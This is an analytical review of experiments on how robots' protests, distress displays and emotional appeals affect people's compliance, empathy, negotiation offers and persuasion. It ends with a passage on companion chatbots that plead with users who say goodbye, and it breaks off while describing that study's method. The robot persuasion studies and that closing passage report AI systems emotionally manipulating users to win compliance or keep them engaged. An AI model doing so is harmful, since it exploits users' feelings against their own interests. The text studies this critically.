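| Nao, written, about its own tower | 2015 follow-up | 11 of 21 (52%) |

*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021), which reviews this work, reports that roughly one-third to one-half of people gave up before the robot ran out of protests. It adds that the researchers found this effect repeatedly, whatever the robot looked like and however it communicated. They did repeatedly find that some people spare the tower, but they checked only once how many do so when the robot doesn't protest.

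Even so, the later groups make the first result more believable. Across all seven groups with a protest, 45 of 106 students (42 percent) spared the tower, and the differences among those groups are small enough to be due to chance. If the protest made no difference, the probability that none of the ten students who faced no protest would spare the tower would be less than one in a hundred.

That calculation pools students from several experiments as if they had all taken part in one, so it is suggestive at best. The group whose robot didn't protest is also so small that up to about 31 percent of people might spare the tower without a protest. The student in the second experiment who never went near the red tower may have been one of them.

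### Was it the distress or the refusal?

Students whose Nao obeyed had to give the order only once, while those whose Nao protested had to give it four times, without being told that the fourth would work. Some may have moved on because they felt sorry for the robot, and others because it wasn't doing what they asked. Some people would surely have given up on the red tower even if Nao had answered the first three orders with a flat "I cannot do that".

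In the follow-up experiment with the wheeled robot, six of the seven students who spared the tower explained why. Five mentioned the robot's possible distress or their own unease, and one of them wrote that they "felt too guilty". The sixth doubted that the robot would ever knock the tower down.

In the experiment with written protests, students seemed to explain themselves differently depending on the form of the protest. After a spoken protest, four of the six students who explained themselves cited the emotional display. After a written one, ten of 11 cited the robot's reluctance, and only one mentioned the crying posture. Yet students spared the tower at least as often after the written protest, which suggests that reluctance can be enough without much pity. It is hard to know what students meant by reluctance, though. They could have been respecting the robot's wishes or just concluding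 that the command didn't work.

Briggs and colleagues suggest testing a robot that refuses without giving a reason, and one that objects without showing emotion. Comparing the two with the original protest would show how much of its influence comes from the refusal, the argument and the sobbing.

Students' ideas about the robot's job may also have mattered. In the experiment with the wheeled robot, the researchers asked whether the robot was "supposed to" knock down the red tower, from 1 (no) to 9 (yes). Students who had the robot knock it down averaged 7.7, and those who spared it averaged 3.9. This difference was much clearer than any in how humanlike the robot seemed to them. When asked what "supposed to" meant, most students referred to the task, and one wrote that the experimenters intended all three towers to fall. The instruction sheet may have influenced these students more than the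 robot's protest did. But they too answered after the tower had been knocked down or spared.

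## Robots that cry when they are shaken, struck or abused

The students who left Nao's red tower standing gave up little, since they could complete the task by knocking down another tower. Participants in experiments by Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, had to spend longer on a boring task if they didn't shake a robot. According to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, which announced her 2024 PhD thesis, most people had no problem shaking a silent robot, but they chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds.

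### A boring task or a shaken robot

In Wieringa's experiments, some participants watched videos of a person treating a robot well or badly, and others shook a robot themselves. The robot either did nothing or reacted as if it were in pain. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes a crying sound from small speakers and eyes that grew larger to look sad. When the robot reacted, people felt guiltier and were less willing to shake it again.

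In the choice experiment, the longer people shook the robot, the less time they had to spend on the task. The design resembles one that Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Peg-Turning Dilemma* for measuring altruism toward robots. Psychologists have used peg turning as a deliberately boring task since the 1950s.

A choice like this is better evidence than hesitation. A pause before pressing Nao's off button has many possible causes and costs only a few seconds. Someone who picks the boring task has accepted something unpleasant to avoid shaking the robot. Let *b* be how much a person dislikes the task and *s* how much they dislike shaking the robot. They will choose the task only if *s* is greater than *b*. If they would shake a silent robot but not a crying one, then

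s(silent) < b < s(crying)

and the crying must have raised their reluctance from below the cost of the task to above it. By making the task longer or shorter, an experimenter could find out how far it rose. Hesitation times can't show this, because nobody knows how much reluctance a second of hesitation represents.

People who spared the robot still gave up little, since they had presumably set the time aside anyway. If, as heise online's *Study* describes, shaking the robot was a way to postpone the task rather than shorten it, they gave up even less.

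The choice doesn't show why people avoided shaking the robot, either. They might have chosen the boring task because they pitied the robot, because they couldn't stand the noise, or because they thought the noise meant the robot was about to break. A robot that beeped just as loudly when shaken would be a useful comparison. People's reported guilt makes pity more likely, since an irritating noise alone shouldn't make anyone feel guilty.

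Radboud University gives no sample sizes, percentages or guilt ratings. "Most people" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent, so its account supports the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size.

Wieringa warns that companies could exploit such reactions, but she doesn't want to ban emotional robots. Most of her participants thought a robot should react realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violence is not OK.

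Popular Science goes well beyond Wieringa's evidence when it suggests that begging might even have helped hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that someone beheaded in Philadelphia in 2015. Wieringa's participants shook the robot because an experimenter asked them to or because it saved them some boredom, whereas a vandal may enjoy the damage. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez et al., 2018) cites earlier research in which children bullied robots for fun or out of curiosity, even when they believed the robots could feel pain or stress.

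### Reading that a robot can show fear

A robot's emotions made less difference when people only read about them. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes two online experiments, with 429 and 677 people, about a fictional robot called George. Half the participants read that George could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear, and the rest read that it had no emotional abilities. They also read either that a Dr. Richardson regularly oiled George's circuits or that he regularly stabbed a scalpel into its sensors.

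People who read about the stabbing thought George was more capable of feeling pain, an effect that psychologists call the "harm-made mind". They also thought Dr. Richardson was less kind and helpful. But Wieringa and colleagues found no evidence that George's emotional abilities strengthened the effect on perceived pain.

This doesn't contradict the shaking experiments. The researchers describe George as able to show fear, but not as crying out when the scalpel goes in. Reading that a robot has "surprising emotional capabilities" is also very different from hearing it cry in your hands. Readers seem to have doubted those capabilities anyway. In a pretest with 75 people, the emotional George scored only 3.25 out of 7 for its capacity to feel, compared with 1.48 for the other George.

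The experiments could also have missed a moderate effect of George's emotional abilities. Even in the larger one, stabbing had to raise the emotional robot's ratings by about 0.43 standard deviations more than the other robot's for the researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In the study they were replicating, the smallest effect of harm itself was only 0.38.

### A mallet and a robot called Frank

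People can also become slower to hurt a robot that doesn't cry. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that looks like an insect. The participants didn't know beforehand that they would have to hit anything. They first watched the Hexbug, which either moved around or lay still. The experimenter then fixed it to a board with a magnet, handed them a mallet and told them to strike it.

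Before that, a third of the participants read a short text about "Frank", a friendly robot that got distracted easily, sometimes escaped and liked the color red. Another third read about an unnamed "object" that had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly since. The rest read nothing. The researchers randomly assigned 16 to 18 people to each of the six combinations of movement and text.

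Darling and colleagues measured hesitation from the end of the instructions to the blow. People hesitated for an average of 5.4 seconds after reading about Frank and 6.1 seconds after reading about the unnamed object, compared with 3.5 seconds after reading nothing. Both increases are uncertain because the study used one-sided tests, which gave p-values just under .05. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about .09.

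The stories made a clear difference only if the Hexbug had been lying still:

| Hexbug | Average wait after a story (seconds) | Average wait without a story (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Still | 6.5 | 2.6 |

The result for the still robot remains clearly significant after correction for four comparisons. The researchers had expected movement to make people hesitate too, but it made no significant difference. They suggest that some people may have disliked the insect-like movement, or that the stories may have led people to expect a more capable robot than the one they saw.

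Nobody read a neutral text, such as a description of the Hexbug's battery and motor, so some of the extra seconds may have come from people wondering what the story had to do with the mallet. The odd order to strike "Frank" can't fully explain the delay, because people waited at least as long after the other story, when the experimenter called the robot "the object".

Darling and colleagues handled refusals better than Horstmann's team, which left them out of its hesitation times. Darling's team counted anyone who refused to strike as having hesitated one second longer than the slowest person who did strike, then compared people's ranks instead of their times. This kept the people the story influenced most in the comparison. However, a refusal counts as little more than a long pause in the averages in seconds, and the researchers don't report how many people refused.

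### Did empathy slow them down?

A story might make a robot seem more valuable as well as more sympathetic. To separate these effects, Darling and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on three kinds of *trait empathy*, a person's general tendency to respond to others' feelings. Participants who scored in the upper half on empathic concern waited 6.4 seconds on average, while those in the lower half waited 3.6. Waiting times did not differ significantly with scores on the other two scales, which measured personal distress and a tendency to identify with fictional characters.

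Darling's team argues that if people had paused only because the robot seemed valuable, the more compassionate ones wouldn't have paused longer. That is reasonable, but compassionate people may also be more careful with other people's property. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the experiment. The team assumed that the timing wouldn't affect how people rated a stable trait, but someone who has just smashed Frank without hesitating might rate their own compassion a little lower than usual.

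The researchers also report that empathy mattered more when the robot had a story. Among people who had seen a still Hexbug, the correlation between empathic concern and hesitation was .37 with a story and −.12 without one. The second figure comes from about 17 people, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −.57 to .38. The researchers focused on the still robots because the stories had made the most difference there. A test of whether the story changed the role of empathy was just significant (p < .044), and the idea needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

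People asked to hit a robot can interpret the task differently. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* describes interviews with people who thought they would have to hit one until the experimenter told them they didn't have to. One reasoned that the experiment was necessary to find out whether the robot worked. Another was excited and "wanted to be the first to properly break it." Thirteen felt tricked afterward. A fast blow could therefore reflect indifference, trust in the researchers or enthusiasm, while a slow one could reflect suspicion of a prank.

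Darling's result suggests that a few sentences of biography can slow people down even when a robot shows no distress, as was the case with the Hexbug. So when a robot chats about itself and then begs, some of its influence could come from the chat. But Nao's plea worked no better after the robot had talked about its birthday and pizza.

### When someone else mistreats the robot

The robot's distress may also influence bystanders. Tan and colleagues had 48 people in the United States share a table with a confederate and Cozmo, a toy robot that makes noises but doesn't talk. The confederate, a 24-year-old man, took turns with the participant on a test of Braille letters and vented his frustration on Cozmo whenever he got one wrong. He began with remarks such as "stupid toy" and later lifted Cozmo, pushed its head down, shook it and finally knocked it over.

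The experimenter had left the room so that her authority would not hold participants back. There was no hidden operator, either. A laptop detected the abuse from Cozmo's motion sensors and from swear words that speech-recognition software picked up, and then triggered one of three responses:

- Cozmo ignored the abuse.
- Cozmo looked sad, then lowered its head and went blank for 15 seconds.
- Cozmo looked sad during the verbal abuse and angry once the man also handled it roughly.

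Each group had 16 people. The researchers also varied whether Cozmo looked happy or sad about the answers in the Braille test (the "empathetic" version) or ignored them (the "indifferent" version).

Forty-five of the 48 participants (94 percent) set Cozmo upright after the man knocked it over, 38 of them in front of him and seven after he had left the room. Nobody directly ordered him to stop, but 27 (56 percent) discouraged him verbally, usually indirectly. One asked, "Does it really bother you that much?"

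Cozmo's response made little difference to what people did. The paper doesn't break down the observed actions by response, but the number who said they had intervened can be worked out from its other figures:

| Cozmo's response to abuse | Said they had intervened | Verbal mistreatment (1–7) | Concern for Cozmo (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 9 of 16 (56%) | 5.06 | 4.90 |
| Looked sad, then shut down | 10 of 16 (63%) | 6.63 | 5.85 |
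| Looked sad, later angry | 8 of 16 (50%) | 5.13 | 4.90 |

One more person said they intervened with the shutdown than with no response at all. That is a difference of about 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −28 to 40, so the experiment could have missed a large effect in either direction. It also could not have shown that a display makes people more likely to pick Cozmo up, because almost everyone did so anyway.

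The shutdown did affect how people felt. People who saw it perceived more verbal mistreatment of Cozmo than the other groups did, although the man followed the same script every time. They were also more distressed than people who saw the sad and angry Cozmo (5.71 against 4.46). According to the paper's abstract, the shutdown also caused more distress than no response, but that difference was not significant in the results section. People were more concerned for Cozmo after a shutdown, but this difference was not significant either when the researchers compared the groups in pairs.

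The experiment doesn't test what happens when a robot cries as someone hurts it, so it can't show that shutting down affects people's feelings and showing emotion doesn't. The shutdown itself included a sad display before the robot collapsed. The robot in the "emotional" group displayed anger, not sadness, while the man shook it and knocked it over. Tan and colleagues suggest that it may have looked able to defend itself. When people explained why they stepped in or righted the robot, five of their reasons were that it was annoying, all from this group.

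### What counts as intervening?

People's reports of whether they had intervened often did not match what they had done. Ten of the 27 who said they had intervened had not moved or touched Cozmo during the task or spoken up against the abuse, so they were probably counting setting it upright as intervening. But 19 of the 21 who said they had not intervened had also set it upright, and nine of the 21 had made at least one comment discouraging the abuse.

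The results on Cozmo's "empathy" are hard to interpret. More people said they had intervened when Cozmo had reacted to the test answers (17 of 24, compared with 10 of 24 when it had not). But more people actually moved it, often out of the man's way, when it had not reacted (12 of 24, compared with 4 of 24 when it had). The researchers suggest that a robot with no part in the task seemed easier to put somewhere else, and that people were more likely to count setting Cozmo upright as intervening if it needed to be upright to take part.

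Pity was the most common reason for helping, but some of the other reasons might also lead people to pick up a knocked-over cup. Across the answers about intervening and about setting Cozmo upright, coders found 18 that mentioned feeling bad for it, 14 that mentioned wanting it to work, 11 that said the treatment wasn't right and 10 that mentioned the good of the experiment. Nine mentioned avoiding damage, with one person adding that they didn't "have robot repair money." Six mentioned wanting things to be orderly.

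Those who held back also had social reasons. Several felt it wasn't their place to tell a stranger how to treat an object, and one feared "being judged for caring about the robot". A robot's distress may move such people without changing what they do, because they worry about what others in the room will think.

### Sad robots looking on

*Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment* (Connolly, Mocz and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 30 people at Yale University. A confederate mistreated one robot while other robots stood by and either looked sad or didn't react.

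Participants intervened more often when the bystander robots looked sad. The Yale Daily News reports that some told the confederate to stop, while others changed the task to try to keep the mistreated robot from provoking him again. Some stepped in just before the abuse. But participants reported similar levels of empathy for the robot, and similar views of how badly the confederate had treated it, whether or not the bystanders looked sad.

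With questionnaires alone, the researchers would therefore have concluded that the sad robots made no difference. The result also suggests that a distress display can change behavior without making people pity the victim more. Someone unsure whether it's silly to defend a robot may look to the others present, and sad bystanders suggest that something is wrong and that speaking up would be welcome. That would also help the person in Tan's experiment who was afraid of being judged.

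In IEEE Spectrum's *Can robots keep humans from abusing other robots*, the researchers suggest two explanations: group dynamics and "subconscious empathy", meaning that people felt for the robot without realizing it. The questionnaire could not refute subconscious empathy, because it only measures feelings that people notice. Measuring skin conductance or heart rate, as Slater's team did in their virtual Milgram experiment, would be a fairer test.

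The experiment may also have missed a difference in feelings because it was small. Equal groups would have had only 15 people each, so the estimated difference in behavior would be imprecise too.

In Tan's experiment, a victim robot that looked sad and shut down changed people's feelings but had no detectable effect on their behavior. Connolly's experiment found that sad bystander robots changed what people did, without detectably changing how they felt. The two experiments also used different tasks and scripts, so comparing them can't show that bystanders are more effective. A single experiment could test this by varying whether the victim cries or stays silent and whether the bystanders look sad or don't react.

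### Watching the abuse on a screen

Several recent studies test whether people care more about a mistreated robot if it looks more human. In most of them, people only watch videos, so they can't step in, and the studies measure their feelings and opinions.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 people one of three 35-second videos of real robots. In one, a person broke the legs off a spiderlike robot one by one. In the others, people kicked or shoved a robot with two legs or a fully humanoid one. The viewers then rated the robot and their own feelings, with higher numbers meaning more of each:

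| Robot | Seemed human | Viewers' anger | Viewers' guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Two-legged | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Humanoid | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 |

Viewers were clearly angrier about the two-legged and humanoid robots than about the spider. According to the abstract, guilt was also significantly higher for both, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the humanoid and the spider is −0.13 to 1.04. This includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

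Webcam software detected an average of 0.42 brief angry expressions per viewer in people watching the two-legged robot, compared with 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the spider. Viewers also rated the two-legged robot the eeriest. Yang and colleagues connect this with the *uncanny valley*, the idea that people find robots unsettling if they look almost but not quite human, and conclude that eeriness may make people more protective.

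But the people in the videos also behaved differently. People laughed as they kicked the two-legged robot, and they taunted the humanoid, while the person with the spider took it apart methodically. Some viewers thought he was testing how well it could walk with damaged legs. Viewers may have been angrier at the other people because they looked like bullies. A fairer test would show the same person doing the same thing, with the same expression, to each robot.

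Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, divided what appear to be the same 201 viewers by their moral outlook. One half put more weight on care and fairness, and the other put relatively more on loyalty, authority and purity. The halves didn't differ significantly in how angry they were. Many viewers in both groups condemned the people in the videos of the two-legged and humanoid robots, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Like the low opinion that Wieringa's readers had of Dr. Richardson, this objection to cruelty doesn't require thinking that the robot suffers.

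Human likeness mattered less in *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, which analyzed 1,395 stories that 465 people wrote about moral and immoral treatment of robots. The stories showed largely the same signs that the writer saw the robot as deserving moral consideration, whatever its shape. Both results may be right, because writing a story gives people time to imagine a robot's point of view, while people watching a short video can respond only to what they see.

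In *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026) studied 103,413 YouTube comments on videos of people mistreating animal-like, humanoid and delivery robots. They distinguish *empathy*, sharing what another seems to feel, from *sympathy*, feeling sorry or concerned for them. Someone can feel sorry for a robot that falls over, for example, without imagining that it is in pain. They argue that viewers of robot abuse mostly express sympathy.

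The researchers had six language-analysis programs sort the comments into positive, neutral and negative. All six agreed on only 27,427 of them, or about 27 percent. One source of disagreement was references to dystopian TV shows, which large language models tended to classify as negative and the other programs mostly classified as neutral. A negative comment also didn't necessarily express sympathy for the robot, since it could instead express contempt for the person kicking it or joke about the robots' eventual revenge.

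## Sad faces and emotional requests in games and everyday tasks

Some experiments test milder appeals than a machine sobbing over an order or crying out when shaken, and nobody in them has to harm anything. A robot looks sad about a dropped egg or a stingy offer, or says it would be happy if the person took its advice. People who give in lose a little time, money or accuracy.

Such a display may arouse sympathy, so that people give way because they feel sorry for the machine or want to please it. People may also infer from it what the other side wants or will do next. For example, someone haggling over a used car may raise their offer when the seller scowls because they think the seller is about to walk away, not because they care about the seller's mood.

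A display that works through sympathy should influence people even when it contains no useful information. If it works by informing them instead, a written message with the same content should do about as well as a face.

### A kitchen robot drops an egg

In *Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016), 23 people made a pretend omelet with BERT2, a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. Each person worked with three versions of the robot, in varying order, and then chose one for a job as a kitchen assistant. BERT A was silent and made no mistakes. BERT B was also silent, but it dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing it over. BERT C dropped an egg too, but it could talk. It asked whether the person was ready for each egg, and after the accident it looked sad, apologized and said it would try something different.

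The robot malfunctioned with two people, which left 21. Fifteen chose C, even though it took about 50 percent longer than the others and often failed to understand what people said. Six chose A and nobody chose B. One man gave C the job despite having to say "yes" four times before it let go of the egg.

C clearly beat B, which was just as clumsy, but C's lead over A is less certain. If people were equally likely to choose A or C, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur about 8 percent of the time.

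The sad face was also only one of several things that set C apart. People who chose it mostly mentioned its ability to communicate, and one said its voice "stopped me wondering what was happening next." This fits the information route, since it helps to know when to hold out your hand. But some people did feel sorry for the robot. At least six visibly reacted to its apology and sad face, and one said you "couldn't help feeling sympathy". Comparing C with a version that talked but never looked sad or apologized would show how much the sympathy mattered.

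After the task, C asked whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. It understood only "yes" and "no", and at least nine people seemed unsure how to answer. One man thought "no" was the appropriate answer but "felt really bad saying it", and felt worse when the robot looked sad. The researchers hadn't programmed any reaction to his answer, so he seems to have imagined the sad look. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad and underlined the second word.

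One woman first answered C's question with "maybe". When the robot didn't understand, she said "yes", but she later gave the job to A. Hamacher and colleagues conclude that people may lie to avoid hurting a robot's feelings. However, this was only one person, and she may have changed her mind rather than lied, because C asked at the end of its own turn, when some participants had yet to meet the other candidates.

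The discomfort was more widespread, but the sad face may not have caused it. Telling any applicant in person that they didn't get the job is awkward, and neither of the other robots asked about the job.

### A mouth that follows the offer

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

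Terada and Takeuchi (2017), in *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face*, had 26 Japanese students make one offer each to a small robot whose head was a screen showing a face drawn with a few lines. Students had 100 points, worth about ten dollars, and set their offer by moving a slider. For half the students, the corners of the robot's mouth turned down as the offer fell and up as it rose. For the rest, the mouth stayed straight.

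Students offered an average of 51.6 points to the robot with the moving mouth and 38.7 to the other, a difference of about 13 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 2 to 24). The lower average is close to the 40 percent that people typically offer each other in this game. Ten of the 13 students who saw the mouth move said afterward that they had realized they were playing against a program.

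Terada and Takeuchi describe the higher offers as altruistic, but a selfish student also had reason to make them, since a frown is a sign that the other player may refuse a low offer and leave the student with nothing. The *dictator game*, in which the other player has to accept any offer, would be a better test of sympathy. If a frown still raised offers there, self-interest couldn't explain the increase.

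Another possible explanation is that students simply moved the slider until the face looked neutral, since the mouth was straight when the offer was exactly 50. Their offers did cluster more tightly when the mouth moved (a standard deviation of 6.9, against 17.4), but this would also have happened if the changing face had reminded students to be fair. Terada and Takeuchi acknowledge the problem and suggest having the neutral face appear at some other offer.

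A second experiment used 40 students in pairs who knew each other. Each student thought the drawn face showed their partner's reactions, but both students were making offers, and software moved the mouth as before. After the researchers excluded two students who had figured out the deception, the average offer was 51.1 with the moving mouth and 40.2 with the static one.

The mouth therefore raised offers by about as much when students thought it was a robot's as when they thought it was an acquaintance's. The media equation predicts this, but the same thing would happen if students were using the mouth as a gauge, since they could read it the same way whoever they thought it belonged to.

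### Selling phones to an angry or sad buyer

Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch, at the University of Southern California, used a longer negotiation. Each participant sold a batch of phones to a virtual buyer, bargaining over the price, the warranty and the service contract. Each term earned the seller points, up to 760 in total, and the researchers measured how many points the seller gave up between the first offer and a later one.

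De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (2011), told 150 students that they would be negotiating with a computer. Earning more points gave them a better chance of winning $100. The computer, acting as the buyer, made the same series of offers to everyone, but it responded to the student's offers with anger, happiness or no emotion, shown either on its face or in writing.

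On average, students conceded 151 points to the angry buyer, 100 to the unemotional one and 48 to the happy one. Only the difference between angry and happy was statistically significant. The result shows how an emotion can win concessions without making anyone feel sorry, though anger is not a distress display. The researchers attribute the difference to people taking anger as a sign that the buyer won't settle for a bad deal, and happiness as a sign that they can ask for more. Written emotions worked about as well as facial ones, as the information route predicts.

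These averages leave out 24 students who reached a deal before the sixth and last round. Following earlier studies, the researchers assumed that these students weren't taking the negotiation seriously. But some may have settled early because the buyer's anger made them give in, in which case excluding them would hide part of the anger's effect.

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2012), in *The Effect of Virtual Agents' Emotion Displays and Appraisals*, added sadness and guilt. They asked 204 people online to imagine selling the phones to a virtual buyer called David. Everyone made the same opening offer, worth 655 points to the seller, and watched a video of David's reaction. They then said what they would offer next and how likely they were to drop out of the negotiation:

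| David's reaction | Average concession (points) | Likelihood of dropping out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97 | 2.9 |
| Joy | 52 | 2.3 |
| Sadness | 77 | 3.4 |
| Anger | 138 | 2.9 |
| Guilt | 126 | 2.7 |

David got 20 points less when he looked sad than when he showed no emotion. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 72 points less to 32 more, so the sad face may have helped him a little, but these results give no evidence that it did. People were also more inclined to drop out after he showed sadness than after he showed joy. The paper still lists sadness, anger and guilt among the emotions that might win concessions.

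The guilty face seems to have worked better, and the researchers suggest that people interpreted it as a cry for help, which would mean it worked through sympathy. However, participants thought the guilty face showed more sadness (4.5 on a seven-point scale) than guilt (3.8). If they were responding with sympathy to an unhappy buyer, it is odd that he got less with the plainly sad face. With about 40 people per group, the 49-point gap between the two faces could also be due to chance.

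The researchers' main explanation is *reverse appraisal*, a version of the information route. People work backward from David's face to what he thinks of the offer, including whether it suits his goals and who is to blame if it doesn't, and then infer what he is likely to do. The data fit this account fairly well. When the researchers controlled for how good participants thought the offer was for David, the joy, sadness or anger they saw in him no longer significantly predicted their concessions.

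But de Melo and colleagues didn't measure sympathy, so their analysis couldn't show whether it mattered too. They also asked participants what David thought of the offer just before asking for the next one, which may have encouraged people to base their next offer on his opinion. And because the sale was imaginary, nobody lost anything by being generous.

### Medicine for a sick baby

The best evidence for sympathy in a negotiation comes from a scenario with much higher stakes. In *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) asked Americans to imagine that an earthquake had cut off their town and that they had to share aid packages with another family. Both families had a sick baby. Participants bargained over medicine, food, water and money with a computer program that showed either a sad or an angry face.

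Before the first experiment's negotiation, the researchers asked 332 people how they felt about giving up the medicine. Of those who stayed past the first rounds, 44 percent said this should not happen no matter how great the benefits, a position the researchers call a *sacred value*. People who held it conceded more if the other side looked sad and less if it looked angry, so anger had the opposite of its usual effect. Participants could also send faces, and when the issue was morally important to them, they tended to respond to a sad face with another sad face.

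A purely strategic bargainer might see a sad opponent as weak and demand more. Dehghani and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this happens when nothing sacred is at stake. Sympathy more easily explains why a bargainer would concede more and look sad in return.

The scenario presented the opponent as another family with a sick baby, though, so participants may have felt sorry for an imaginary parent, as readers do for a character in a novel, rather than for a machine. The experiment doesn't show that anyone would give up medicine because a computer looked sad about its own situation.

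### Faces that signal the next move

The *prisoner's dilemma* is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Terada and Takeuchi describe an earlier experiment by de Melo's group in which people played many rounds against two virtual agents. Both agents used the same strategy, *tit for tat*, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. One showed emotions that suggested it wanted both players to do well, while the other's suggested it cared only about its own result. People cooperated significantly more with the first agent.

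This fits the information route because cooperating is risky unless the other player cooperates too, and the faces gave people a clue about whether that would happen. De Melo's group also replaced the faces with written statements such as "I really don't like this outcome and I blame you for it." These had the same effects, so people didn't need to see a face to judge whether the other player would cooperate.

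De Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues (2018), in *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing*, compared virtual characters controlled by people with ones controlled by software. When a character's emotions signaled an intention to compete, participants cooperated as little with human-controlled characters as with software-controlled ones. Participants may have been protecting themselves from a rival, in which case it would matter little whether the rival had feelings.

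### "It would make me happy"

Guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar is a useful test of emotional persuasion, because a robot that appeals to its own feelings gives people no reason to think its guess is right.

In Saunderson and Nejat's *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess* (2019), 200 people estimated the number of beans in a jar after two small robots suggested different answers. The researchers compared ten ways of persuading people, and the University of Toronto's engineering news site describes several of them. In the emotional approach, the robot clutched its hands to its chest and said it would be happy if the person used its guess. In the logical approach, it pointed at the jar as if counting and said its computer vision system could detect the number. In other approaches, it said "please" or told people they would be idiots to ignore its advice.

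Saunderson had expected logic to work better, but the emotional request did slightly better. The experiment tested ten strategies, so such a narrow lead means little, and the paper's only conclusion about the two approaches is that both deserve further research.

The follow-up, *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction* (2022), made a more direct comparison. Saunderson and Nejat had one robot make either an emotional or a logical appeal while a second robot behaved neutrally. The emotional appeal influenced people's answers significantly more than the logical appeal or the neutral behavior did. People in business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer to the robots' suggestions than people in the life sciences and humanities. Age and gender made no significant difference.

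People's desire to please the emotional robot explains its greater success better than information about the beans does, since only the logical robot gave a reason to trust its number. Saunderson noticed people saying "aww" and calling the emotional robot cute, but being charmed by a robot isn't the same as pitying it. The robot mentioned only how happy it would be, and left people to imagine its disappointment. Changing a guess about jelly beans is also a small favor.

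### A frightened guide

People may also learn something about their own situation from a robot's fear. Moshkina (2012), in *Improving Request Compliance through Robot Affect*, had 48 people play inspectors at a mock disaster site in a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A Nao robot showed them around from a raised platform. Partway through, the overhead lights went out, and Nao soon announced that the structure was unsafe and that "we need to evacuate immediately." It then turned toward the door and said, "Please proceed to the exit."

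Nao said the same words to everyone, but its manner differed across three groups. In the first, it stayed calm. In the second, it seemed nervous, lowering its head, glancing from side to side, clenching its hands and speaking in a higher, faster voice. In the third, it did all this and also crouched in fear with a hand in front of its face.

| Nao's manner | People on video | Moved after the first request | Average time to reach a marker near the robot (seconds) |
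|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 14 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Nervous | 14 | 4 (29%) | 5.4 |
| Nervous and afraid | 13 | 4 (31%) | 4.0 |

Eight of the 27 people with a nervous or frightened Nao robot started to leave when it first mentioned evacuating, compared with none of the 14 whose robot was calm. If the robot's manner made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

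The times partly repeat the same result, so they are not fully separate evidence that people left faster. Moshkina started timing at the second request. By then, the eight people who had responded to the first had already taken a few steps toward the exit, so they had less distance to cover.

Moshkina suggests that Nao's display of fear worked as a danger signal. She also expected the robot's nervousness to be contagious, and people who saw the most frightened version reported feeling more nervous afterward than those who saw the calm one. Someone can catch another's nervousness without feeling sympathy for them. Contagion may even strengthen the danger signal, since people who feel nervous may take the feeling as a sign of serious danger.

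Faster, higher speech sounds urgent whether or not the speaker seems afraid, so the voice alone might have been enough. Testing a robot that spoke urgently but stood upright and kept its hands still would help separate the effect of the voice from that of posture and hand movements.

Sympathy is a poor explanation for these results. Everyone could see that Nao couldn't get off its platform, so someone who felt sorry for it might have stayed to comfort it or tried to carry it out. An experiment could test sympathy against the alternative, that people took the robot's fear as a warning, by having the frightened robot ask people to stay and help it. If they took its fear mainly as a warning, they would still leave.

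## Companion chatbots that plead when users say goodbye

Millions of people talk to *AI companions*, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners and may ask users to stay when they try to leave. These chatbots are now usually built on large language models. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) summarizes his team's research on how they reply when users say goodbye and whether the replies keep people talking. The team published a first version in 2025 and has revised it since.

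These chatbots write their own replies, so they need no hidden operator. Users also have less to decide than participants in most of the robot experiments, since nobody asks them to shock, shake or switch off anything. But the pleas occur in products that people use every day, and the companies profit from continued use.

### What the apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the user for four exchanges of small talk. The researchers then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They used new accounts or fresh conversations so that an app couldn't draw on earlier chats. The paper's abstract describes these as real farewells, although GPT-4o was playing the user.

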